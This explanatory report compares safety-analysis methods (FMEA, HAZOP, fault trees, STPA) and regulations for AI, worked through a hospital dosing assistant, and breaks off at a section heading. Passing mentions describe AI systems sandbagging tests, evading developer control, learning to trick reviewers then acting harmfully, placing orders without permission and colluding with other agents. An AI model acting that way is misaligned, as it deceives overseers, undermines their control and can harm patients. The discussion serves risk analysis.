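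The FAA does not think it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If a design relies on a pilot to correct a failure, the manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that the pilot will recognise it, and that the pilot can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The dosing assistant relies on the pharmacist in the same way. Even without knowing how often pharmacists make mistakes, the hospital could tell that the assistant would fail the first check in the pounds-and-kilograms scenario, because the screen doesn't show the weight.

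### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, puts hazard analysis in the concept phase, before engineers design the hardware or software. For example, a team planning an automatic braking system considers what would happen if the brakes came on for no reason in a car park or on a busy motorway. For each situation, it rates how severe the injuries could be, how often cars are in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. From these ratings, the team assigns a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or determines that ordinary quality management is enough. It then writes a safety goal, such as "the brakes must not come on hard without cause", and the level determines how rigorous the later design and testing have to be.

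This analysis covers malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with cases where a system works as designed but still falls short, such as when a camera doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a bulky costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in vehicles. Under it, engineers derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, and they also set requirements for the training data. For example, a scenario in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk could lead to a requirement for more images taken at dusk. The team would want that scenario before it collects the data, and might find others when it tests the trained model.

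The medical device standard, ISO 14971, would suit the dosing assistant if regulators treated it as a device. The supplier would state the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, and describe the sequences of events that could expose a patient to them. It would then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm and decide whether it had to reduce the risk. The standard puts safer design first, protective measures second, and information and training last, much like the Department of Defense's ranking. For the pounds-and-kilograms scenario, the supplier would first consider accepting weights only from metric scales, then an alarm, and finally a warning in the manual.

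A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 also has to keep collecting information after it sells the device. If pharmacists start pasting Polish discharge letters into the assistant, the manufacturer has to add mistranslation to its analysis. The standard requires scenarios before testing and again after release, which allows for gaps in the first list.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies much of this approach to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI built into some regulated products. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then has to evaluate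 the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, consider further risks that appear in data collected after release, and act on the risks it has identified.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A pharmacist's use of the dosing assistant to translate a letter seems to fit this definition. The supplier might argue that nobody could have predicted this use, but it could hardly argue that again after the first hospital had reported it.

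A company would be unwise to read Article 9 as requiring measures only against the risks of intended use. The clause that requires measures refers back only to those risks, but a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks identified in all the earlier steps as far as is technically feasible. An explanatory passage on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page also mentions misuse, and risks that arise when a system interacts with its environment.

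More importantly, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a hospital cuts its pharmacy staff by half and the remaining pharmacists approve doses without reading them, the provider could perhaps slow down the approval screen, but it can't hire more pharmacists for the hospital, so somebody at the hospital has to analyse that scenario.

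Article 9 doesn't specify whether analysis must come before the first test. The provider has to test at suitable points during development, and in any case before selling the system or putting it into service. One purpose of testing is to find the right measures against risk, so the results feed back into the analysis. But the provider has to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. The supplier of the dosing assistant, for example, can't run it on 1,000 records, find three dangerous doses and then decide that three is acceptable. To choose a sensible threshold, the supplier must already have considered what harm a wrong dose could do.

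No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. Its duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* timeline gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. A provider whose product already needs a risk management process under another EU law may combine that process with the one Article 9 requires, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) reports that the Commission will issue guidelines on how to do so. A medical device maker might then need one analysis instead of two overlapping ones.

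### Rules for the most capable models

General-purpose models come under a different part of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, and requires failure scenarios more explicitly than Article 9 does. A company that signs must identify its model's "systemic risks", which always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must develop scenarios in which the harm could occur, then use them to model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art.

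The Code requires a full assessment before a company puts a model on the market and lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. A company can therefore write many of its scenarios after training, when redesign is expensive. The Code also doesn't prescribe a method, and "state of the art" is a weak standard because the field hasn't agreed on what the state of the art is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they review both before release. They must also publish a summary of their assessments by the time they release a new model. The law itself specifies which losses count as catastrophic, broadly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion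 in damage, from a single incident. It also lists which causes count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

California's legislators therefore did the first part of a backward search, defining the disasters, and left the rest to the companies. A company has to describe its approach to these risks, but the law doesn't require it to write out the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster. A faulty dosing model that killed one patient a week in different hospitals would probably fall outside the law's definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

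| Rules | When scenarios are due | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: ARP4761A and FAA guidance | Early in design, with updates | Limits on probability; no catastrophe from a single failure |
| Cars: ISO 26262 | Concept phase | Safety goals, with a level of rigour from A to D |
| Medical devices: ISO 14971 | During design and again after release | Risk controls, with safer design first |
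| High-risk AI: Article 9 | Throughout the life cycle; the article refers to risks, not scenarios | Design measures first; testing before sale |
| General-purpose AI: EU Code of Practice | Before release at the latest | Risk modelling and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Frontier AI: California's SB 53 | No explicit duty to write any | Publication of a framework, which the company must then follow |

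### What AI developers describe

The large AI companies had published safety frameworks before any of these AI rules applied to them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, dating from 2024 and 2025, mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Companies revise these documents often and may do more careful analysis than they publish. Still, an outsider who read those versions could not have checked how a company arrived at its list of dangers, or what it might have missed.

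*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a February 2026 review, reports that most of the companies instead use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These thresholds are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a company might restrict access to a model that can give a novice real help making a pathogen. A company can test for such an ability without first describing every way someone might use it.

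The disadvantage is that ability is only one part of a failure scenario, since the harm also depends on who has access to the model, what tools they connect it to, and who is likely to notice. The review acknowledges that Meta and OpenAI link some thresholds to general harm scenarios, but argues that these mostly show that a harm is possible and often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is. This makes it harder for a company to justify a particular precaution or decide how strong it should be, because the precaution isn't tied to a specific chain of events.

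Many frameworks focus mostly on what a model can do and on its tendencies, such as "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). They focus less on what a developer or customer connects the model to and allows it to do. The dosing assistant would be much more dangerous if the hospital let it send orders straight to an infusion pump, even though the same model would get the same score on a medical exam.

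The review also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It classes this as a failure to apply existing knowledge rather than an unsolved scientific problem, so companies could presumably do better without waiting for new research.

Other gaps are harder to close, such as where to draw the boundary of the analysis. A hospital may buy an assistant from a supplier that has adapted another company's model and connected it to a third company's database. The review finds no standard way to list such dependencies or to settle who is responsible where the parts meet. The weight field in the dosing example is at one of these points. The model's developer knows nothing about the field, and the maker of the records software may not know that a language model reads it.

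Records of past accidents help less in AI than in aviation. AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that attracted attention rather than the most frequent or serious ones, and they can't contain failures that haven't happened yet. Published lists of AI risks can remind a team of a risk it had forgotten, but the review warns, citing earlier work by Koessler and Schuett, that they can also make an analysis look more complete than it is. The review also finds little evidence on how well many of the newer safeguards work, so a team may know which control it would like to list in its analysis without knowing whether that control will work.

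Companies also increasingly judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much danger it adds compared with something else, such as a competitor's model. Aviation's limit of one in a billion, by contrast, does not depend on how safe other aircraft are. Judging a model by marginal risk is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the review warns that the total risk can rise unnoticed if each company compares its model with the last one released. If every release were 10% more dangerous than the one before, each step would look small, but after ten releases the danger would be about 2.6 times its original level.

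### Whether such duties only produce paperwork

A common objection to rules of this kind, which has some merit, is that companies will write documents to satisfy the regulator and build what they were going to build anyway. The aircraft battery that malfunctioned twice in two weeks had a calculated failure rate, and the Mars Polar Lander had a safety assessment. Companies may also prefer vague scenarios, because a precise description of a disaster would be awkward in court if the disaster then happened. *Open Problems* notes that companies may try to game the categories and thresholds that regulators use to decide which rules apply.

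A written scenario can force a decision if the rules attach a consequence to it. When an aircraft team classes a failure as catastrophic, it must show that no single fault could cause that failure. If it can't, the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft. The amount of work also depends on the danger. For a simple, conventional system whose failure would have only minor effects, the FAA may accept a review of the design and installation without a detailed analysis.

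Scenarios are also more useful when a team writes them out in detail. Suppose the supplier of the dosing assistant records "wrong dose; pharmacist reviews all proposals". That entry could stay on file for years without anyone learning from it. If the supplier instead writes out the pounds-and-kilograms scenario step by step, someone can check the screen. *Open Problems* recommends that a risk register, the document that lists the risks, also record the scope, assumptions and methods behind them and how they changed over time. An outside reviewer could then ask why nobody had considered the scales.

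This reply is strongest for aviation, where the class of a failure limits the design. Article 9 should have some effect once it applies, because it puts design measures ahead of instructions and requires thresholds before testing, but a provider could still meet it with a shallow list of risks if nobody examined the list closely. SB 53 depends mostly on disclosure. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but a company whose framework requires only entries like the supplier's first one can comply, and the public will see only a summary.

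## Failure mode analysis, HAZOP and fault trees

AI rules mostly let companies choose their method, and a company new to this kind of analysis will probably begin with one of three old ones. FMEA starts from the parts of a system, HAZOP from what passes between the parts, and a fault tree from an unwanted outcome. A hospital that tried all three on the dosing assistant would get three rather different lists of failures, and some failures that are hard to find with one method are obvious with another.

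### Filling in an FMEA worksheet

An FMEA needs a list of the system's parts, or of the steps in a piece of work, and people who know them well. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a paper on how safety engineering methods apply to machine learning, describes the procedure. For each part, the team writes down what it should do, how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and what might catch it.

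The team also gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence (O) is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection (D) is how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks, so a 10 means that nobody would notice in time. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, or RPN, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. Part of the hospital's worksheet might look like this, with invented scores:

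| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Holds a wrong weight | Dose is wrong for the patient's size | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Patient record | Receives kidney results late | Drug builds up in the blood | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Language model | Takes a relative's dose from a note | Patient gets somebody else's dose | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Pharmacist's screen | Goes blank | Pharmacist works out the dose by hand | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
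| Order list | Shows an approved order hours late | Treatment starts late | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |

Scores like these mean little unless the team agrees what each number means. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties occurrence scores to frequencies, from under 0.01% for the lowest score to over 5% for the highest. It ties detection scores to the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from under 1 in 10,000 to over 1 in 5. It also argues that anyone who knows nothing about a model's robustness has to assume the model is unreliable. On that advice, the hospital should raise the occurrence score for the relative's dose from 4 to perhaps 8 until it has tested the assistant on awkward notes. A score of 8 would raise the RPN to 432, the highest on the sheet.

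The detection score in the first row is wrong. The team gave it a 3 because a pharmacist checks every dose and would presumably notice a wrong weight. But the pharmacist's screen doesn't show the weight, so the score should be 10 and the RPN 270. Whoever fills in the row for the record has to know that the screen leaves out the weight. The row for the screen doesn't list this as a failure, because the screen is working as designed. Gaps like this are one reason advocates of STPA claim that it finds more than FMEA does.

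The mistake could easily change which failures get examined. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined only the failures that scored 100 or more, to keep the number manageable. With the same cut-off, the hospital would set aside the row that covers the pounds-and-kilograms scenario and spend its time on late orders.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

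Two rows on the sheet have the same score, 216, but few hospitals would regard them as equally urgent. In one (9 × 4 × 6), the patient gets somebody else's dose and may die. In the other (6 × 6 × 6), the patient waits some hours for a drug.

The scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three such scores, the RPN, doesn't measure an amount of anything. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, make this point about FMEA in hospitals, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the three highest are 1,000, 900 and 810. Some RPNs, such as 120, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

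Bowles also objected that the same small change in one score can have very different effects, depending on the other scores. Both 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 make 192, but adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216. This objection seems weaker than the others, because extra severity also matters more for common failures in a proper calculation of expected harm.

A more serious problem appears when the ranks stand for probabilities. Suppose the hospital puts the medical frequencies above at the two ends of its ten-point scales and spaces the steps between them by equal ratios. Each step in occurrence then roughly doubles the frequency, and each step in detection multiplies the chance of a miss by about 2.3. Now compare two failures:

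- With O = 10 and D = 1, the failure happens in about 5% of cases and slips through once in 10,000, so it gets past the checks about 5 times in a million.
- With O = 5 and D = 5, it happens in about 0.16% of cases and slips through about 0.3% of the time, which also comes to about 5 in a million.

The two failures are equally likely to reach a patient, yet O × D is 10 for the first and 25 for the second. On scales like this, a team would do better to add the scores, because each step up the scale already multiplies the underlying probability.

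The car industry dropped the RPN in 2019, when the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American industry body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced it with an "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. The team must improve the controls or write down why the present ones are good enough if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and may do so if it is low. According to Quality Digest (2020), the table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The relative's dose should therefore rank above the late order.

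The older approach already included a partial remedy, which was to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. A hospital that followed this rule would have kept the wrong-weight row. But neither the rule nor the table can correct a score based on a false belief about what the pharmacist sees.

### Whether two teams agree

The arithmetic would matter less if different teams produced similar worksheets. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested whether they do in two hospitals of the same English health trust. Of 70 staff invited, 14 took part, in two teams that each included a senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist. Both teams analysed a process that the dosing assistant would partly carry out: how their hospitals prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or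 hearing if the dose is wrong.

The teams drew similar maps of the process, and each listed 50 ways it could fail, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' five highest-ranked failures were entirely different. One team worried most about unclear changes on the drug chart and test results that never reached the doctor, and the other about doses given late or at the wrong rate.

The scores differed even more. The first team's highest RPN was 168. If the trust had decided to act on every failure scoring 168 or more, it would have dealt with three using the first team's scores and 34 using the second's. Leaving out the detection scores reduced the gap between the teams' totals from more than threefold to about 1.7 times.

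Shebl suspects that the teams' make-up explains some of this. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. People seem to list failures in the parts of the work they know. If so, a team with no nurse may analyse the dosing assistant without ever hearing about the scale that shows pounds.

Two teams are a very small sample, and some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in how two hospitals do the same job. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two institutions that use the same equipment for the same radiotherapy. The institutions shared six of their top 20 failures, while different professions shared nine or ten. The study attributes the gap between institutions mainly to details of how each one works, in which case both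 lists could be right.

An abstract in *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a collection from a medical physics conference, reports a more favourable result. A radiotherapy team scored 81 steps of its work, divided them into high, intermediate and low risk, and on review wanted to move only ten to a different class. The abstract concludes that people agree more on rough classes than on exact numbers. That is plausible, but colleagues who have just discussed the scores together agree more easily than teams that have never met.

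The way a team combines its members' opinions can also change how it ranks failures, as Ashley and Armitage (2010) found in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. They prefer discussion until the team agrees, because averaging hides why members differ. Shebl's teams discussed every score until they agreed, so discussion can settle differences within a team and still leave two teams disagreeing.

Shebl and two colleagues later checked the antibiotic worksheets against the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports from three years, nine described failures that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. A consultant who read the worksheets noticed other gaps, including the recording of the patient's weight. Shebl and colleagues also found little relation between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. That comparison is weak, because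 there were only 22 reports and hospital staff don't report everything, but the teams should still have listed omitted doses.

Failure mode and effects analysis takes a lot of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) looked at published hospital studies in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes their estimate that one analysis takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 topics over six months, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time.

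Shebl and colleagues still consider FMEA useful for understanding how a process works, but advise hospitals not to set priorities by it alone. Their two antibiotic teams listed 50 failures each and 83 different failures between them, so a hospital with 14 willing people might learn more by splitting them into two groups and pooling the lists than by having all 14 debate whether a score should be 6 or 7.

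### HAZOP

Neither antibiotic team wrote down that a patient might get no dose at all, although the second put late doses at the top of its list. A HAZOP makes that kind of oversight less likely, because the team has to apply the word "no" to every flow.

The team needs a drawing of the design that shows what flows from each part to the others, and a description of what each flow should be like. It then applies each guide word to each flow and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen, what would cause it, what it would lead to and what would stop it. The team records the deviations in a table, with their causes, consequences, safeguards and any agreed actions. Scores are optional.

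For example, a team might examine the flow of dose proposals from the model to the pharmacist. The intention might be that one proposal for the patient reaches the pharmacist within five minutes of the doctor choosing a drug. "No" means that no proposal arrives, perhaps because the model is offline or has refused to answer. The team then asks who would notice. If the pharmacist's screen looks the same when the connection has broken as when there is nothing to approve, it may be that nobody would notice until a patient missed a dose.

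"More" can mean two things here. The obvious meaning is that the proposed dose is too large, but there could also be more proposals than usual. If 60 proposals arrive at once when a ward round ends, a pharmacist who normally spends two minutes on each has two hours' work and will probably start to skim. The FMEA worksheet has no row for this because no part has failed.

"Late" can also mean several things. A proposal could arrive after the patient was due the drug. It could arrive on time but use yesterday's kidney test. Or the pharmacist could approve it on time, but two hours after the doctor had changed the prescription. The hospital could deal with the last two cases by making each proposal expire when the patient's record changes.

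The team uses "other than" to ask what could arrive in place of a proper proposal. It could be a dose for another patient, a dose in micrograms that the screen shows as milligrams, a question, or a translated discharge letter. If someone remembered that pharmacists get letters in Polish, the team would add translation to the list before the hospital had installed anything.

For a language model, though, "other than" covers an enormous range of possibilities, because the model can produce almost any text. Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for flows with a few measurable properties, such as rate, temperature and pressure, which a team can work through in a morning. With a language model, the guide word prompts the question but provides no criterion for when the answer is complete, and the team will stop when it runs out of ideas or time.

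The method also depends on which flows the drawing shows. In the pounds-and-kilograms scenario, the proposal looks ordinary, so the team could examine the flow of proposals at length without finding the cause. If the drawing also shows weights passing from the ward scale into the record, the team can find the cause by asking what "other than kilograms" would mean.

HAZOP teams also use the guide word "as well as" for something extra in the flow. The dosing assistant, for example, might give an explanation as well as a dose. A team could reasonably record this as harmless or even helpful, since it gives the pharmacist something to check. To see how the explanation could cause harm, the team has to consider the model's error and the pharmacist's check together, but HAZOP and FMEA normally examine one deviation or failure at a time.

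### Fault trees

Fault trees are used to analyse combinations of failures. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and uses knowledge of the design to work back to its causes, stopping at events that need no further explanation or for which there are data. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all have to happen.

The backward search from a child's overdose turns into a tree with a wrong dose at the top. Under it, an OR gate joins a slip by the nurse and a wrong order. The wrong order has an AND gate, which joins the model's wrong proposal and the pharmacist's miss. The wrong proposal has an OR gate of its own, for a wrong weight in the record or a relative's dose taken from a note. (A full tree would have more causes.) With N for the nurse's slip, W for the wrong weight, R for the relative's dose and P for the pharmacist's miss, the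 tree amounts to:

Wrong dose given = N OR ((W OR R) AND P)

The analyst can use this to work out the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The sets here are {N}, {W, P} and {R, P}. W, R and P together would also cause a wrong dose, but that set isn't minimal, because either W or R can be removed without preventing the error. Analysts usually look first at the sets with only one member. From {N}, the hospital can see without knowing any probabilities that no safeguard would stop a slip by the nurse from reaching the patient.

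If there are probabilities, the tree also shows how to combine them. Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong and that the pharmacist misses 1 wrong proposal in 20. Leaving out the nurse's slips, the chance that a proposal leads to a wrong dose is

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

At 500 proposals a day, the hospital would give a wrong dose about once every 40 days.

### Safeguards that fail together

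The multiplication is correct only if the pharmacist misses 1 in 20 of the proposals that the model gets wrong. In symbols, P(wrong and missed) = P(wrong) × P(missed, given wrong). Analysts often use the pharmacist's general error rate for the second term, which assumes that the check works equally well whatever the model has done.

Now suppose that the assistant adds a fluent explanation to every proposal, including the wrong ones, and that the pharmacist has come to lean on it and misses half of the wrong doses. The chance of a wrong dose is now

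1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

That is one every four days. The model makes no more mistakes than before, and the same pharmacist might still catch 19 out of 20 wrong doses in a test that leaves out the explanations. The two safeguards have become dependent because the model that makes the error also weakens the check. To get a figure for the fault tree, the hospital would have to measure what share of the model's own errors pharmacists catch with the explanations on the screen.

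Dependence may also affect only some errors. Suppose one in ten wrong proposals comes from a wrong weight. The pharmacist can't see the weight, so misses all of these, but misses only 1 in 20 of the rest. Overall, the pharmacist misses 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, of wrong proposals, and about 1 proposal in 6,900 leads to a wrong dose. More than two-thirds of those wrong doses come from the weight field, which causes only a tenth of the model's errors.

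The tree should also change. While the screen hides the weight, the set {W, P} reduces to {W}, because a wrong weight alone is enough. Showing the weight makes the pharmacist a second check again, although a pharmacist who has never seen the child may still accept 44 kilograms.

A hospital might instead add a second language model to check the first. If each made 1 error in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in a million proposals. But if half of the first model's errors came from notes that would mislead both, both would be wrong about once in 2,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying component reliabilities without support for the assumption that the components fail independently.

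Fault trees have other weaknesses when one of the components learns. Events in an ordinary tree either happen or don't, so a dose 5% too high and a dose ten times too high may count as the same event. A tree also has no loops, so the analyst can't draw what happens if the hospital retrains the assistant on doses that pharmacists wrongly approved. And a tree can look complete when it isn't, so missing branches are easy to overlook.

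### FMEA for machine learning

To use FMEA on an AI system, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a part. Engineers can't usefully go through a language model's billions of numerical settings and ask how each might fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the development of image generators, analysing three scopes along the process separately. One researcher spent 10 to 12 hours per method on each scope. According to the study, the choice of scope can drastically change the results.

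One answer is to treat the development work as the system. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) adapts the version of FMEA that car makers use for manufacturing. It divides machine learning into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and provides a worksheet already filled in with failures and common remedies for each step. Guide words similar to those in a HAZOP, such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", help the team find causes. For example, if a request for data takes too long, the model may learn from out-of-date information, such as road data from the wrong season.

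Using the worksheet, the dosing assistant's supplier might discover at the first step that its request for patient records left out children's wards. When it validates the data, it could check that every weight has a unit. The worksheet also recommends against letting a deployed model keep learning by itself, since nobody will have tested what it learns.

Schmitt and colleagues keep the RPN and its problems, and their 2025 paper includes no worked application. None of its 11 steps is about what a pharmacist can see on a screen, so a supplier could complete the whole worksheet and still build the pounds-and-kilograms failure into its product. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly fixes this. It adds a "Step Zero" in which the team defines the problem and looks for hazards in the whole system before starting on the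 data. It also gives new criteria for the three scores, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning, and illustrates the additions with self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed a different version called AI-FMEA, which covers the system in use and sorts failures into four levels. If the dosing assistant took a dose from the wrong person's note, a technical component would have failed. If it relied on an out-of-date result in its memory and skipped a check, its operating loop would have failed. If it placed an order without permission, its conduct would have failed. The fourth level covers failures of networks and governance, such as two AI checkers agreeing because they share a source. Pan and colleagues stress that one incident can involve several levels.

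Their worksheet lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Leaving the scores out may not matter much, given their poor record in hospitals. But a team still has to decide what to work on first, and it can't learn from a general list that the weight field matters more than, say, the risk of two agents colluding.

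Scoring is hardest for failures that nobody has yet seen in ordinary use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) offers a sample row in which an AI system learns during training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions of its own. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, because the system is hiding its aims. It concludes that the resulting "extreme" score justifies more investment in measuring and reducing the risk. Ordinary FMEA scores don't support that conclusion. A severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 10 multiply to 200, which is less than the 216 for a late order on the hospital's worksheet. The occurrence score is also a guess. The severity may well justify the investment, even though the product doesn't.

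*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of failures in AI agents and states that the ratings are its authors' judgements and have not been validated. The ratings take into account how far the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether people could detect the problem before it did harm. A team that used these ratings in an FMEA would need to avoid counting detection twice, because an FMEA also scores detection separately.

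### Sorting alarms with FMEA

Some engineers use FMEA's severity classes once a system is running to decide which warnings a person should read. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company Reins AI, tried this on an AI system that examines audit documents. They created 120 sets of documents for fictional companies, put one error into each of 100 sets, and ran the system 220 times, including on error-free versions of the same documents. They knew beforehand that the system had two serious defects. One part read every document as if it were an invoice, and another was supposed to compare documents but received none.

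Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings. The sorting rules sent 243 of them to a person and the rest to automatic tracking. Of those 243, 220 arose because hidden files in the test set-up had inflated the document count, so only 23 concerned the system itself. The rules sorted findings by severity alone, because a single artificial test couldn't provide realistic figures for how often failures would recur or how widely they would spread.

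The monitors did not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because the invoice defect produced the same large number of findings in both. Boston and colleagues sensibly conclude that a team should repair such basic defects before it tries to detect subtler mistakes. They could recognise the defect because its findings were almost identical in every run. The sorting rules alone would not have alerted anyone to it, since the engineers had rated that type of finding "marginal" in advance, and more than 10,000 reports of it went to automatic tracking.

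## Analysing control and feedback with STPA

A team using FMEA, HAZOP or a fault tree can find the pounds-and-kilograms scenario only if somebody happens to know that the pharmacist's screen leaves out the weight. STPA requires the team to write down what information each decision-maker gets, which gives the team a better chance of noticing what is missing. The method builds on Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem.

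*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) explains control using four conditions from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. The pharmacist in the dosing example aims for a safe dose, can approve or reject a proposal, and has a mental model of the patient. But the pharmacist can't observe the patient's weight, so that model may be wrong.

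A 2021 outage at Google also came from missing information. One of Google's programs cuts the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was much too low, so the new quota it calculated was also much too low. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it never notified anybody. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

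An engineer who sees this as a chain of events would probably only correct the usage figure, while one who sees it as a control problem would also ask who could have stopped the cut and what they would have needed to know. Falzone and Sloss point out that the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, so Google had plenty of time to act.

### The four steps

The hospital has already done most of the first step by listing its losses and hazards. It then turns each hazard into constraints on the system. In a workshop exercise on software outages, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, write two constraints for each hazard, one to prevent it and one for what must happen if prevention fails. For the hospital's first hazard, these might be:

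- No order may stay open if its dose is outside the patient's safe range.
- If such an order does open, someone who can stop it must find out before the nurse gives the dose.

In the second step, the team draws a control structure, which is a diagram of who controls what. Arrows pointing down show commands and arrows pointing up show feedback. For the dosing assistant, the diagram would contain roughly this:

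| Controller | Commands | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set rules for the assistant; suspend it | Incident reports |
| Doctor | Choose, change or cancel a drug | Test results; the patient |
| Assistant | Propose a dose | Patient record; the doctor's choice |
| Pharmacist | Approve or reject a proposal | Drug, proposed dose, latest kidney test |
| Nurse | Give the dose | Order list; the patient |

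The pharmacist's row contains no weight, nothing about what happens after approval, and no command for withdrawing an approval. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a similar case, in which a diagram with only four boxes immediately showed that one program lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

The team has to decide whether the assistant belongs in the table, since officially it only gives advice. But if pharmacists approve nearly everything it proposes, the assistant is effectively choosing the doses, so it makes sense to analyse its proposals as commands.

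In the third step, the team takes each command and works out when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the pharmacist's approval:

- **Not given:** the pharmacist doesn't approve a safe dose before the patient is due it.
- **Given wrongly:** the pharmacist approves a dose outside the patient's safe range.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the pharmacist approves a dose after the doctor has cancelled the drug.
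- **Given for the wrong duration:** the pharmacist leaves a repeating order in force after the patient's kidneys have worsened.

For each of these unsafe control actions, the team records the controller, the command, the circumstances and the hazard that could follow. The circumstances matter because an approval that is safe at nine o'clock may be unsafe at ten. The team can also reverse each entry to make a requirement, such as that nobody may leave a repeating order in force once the patient's kidney function has worsened.

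### An alert that arrives after approval

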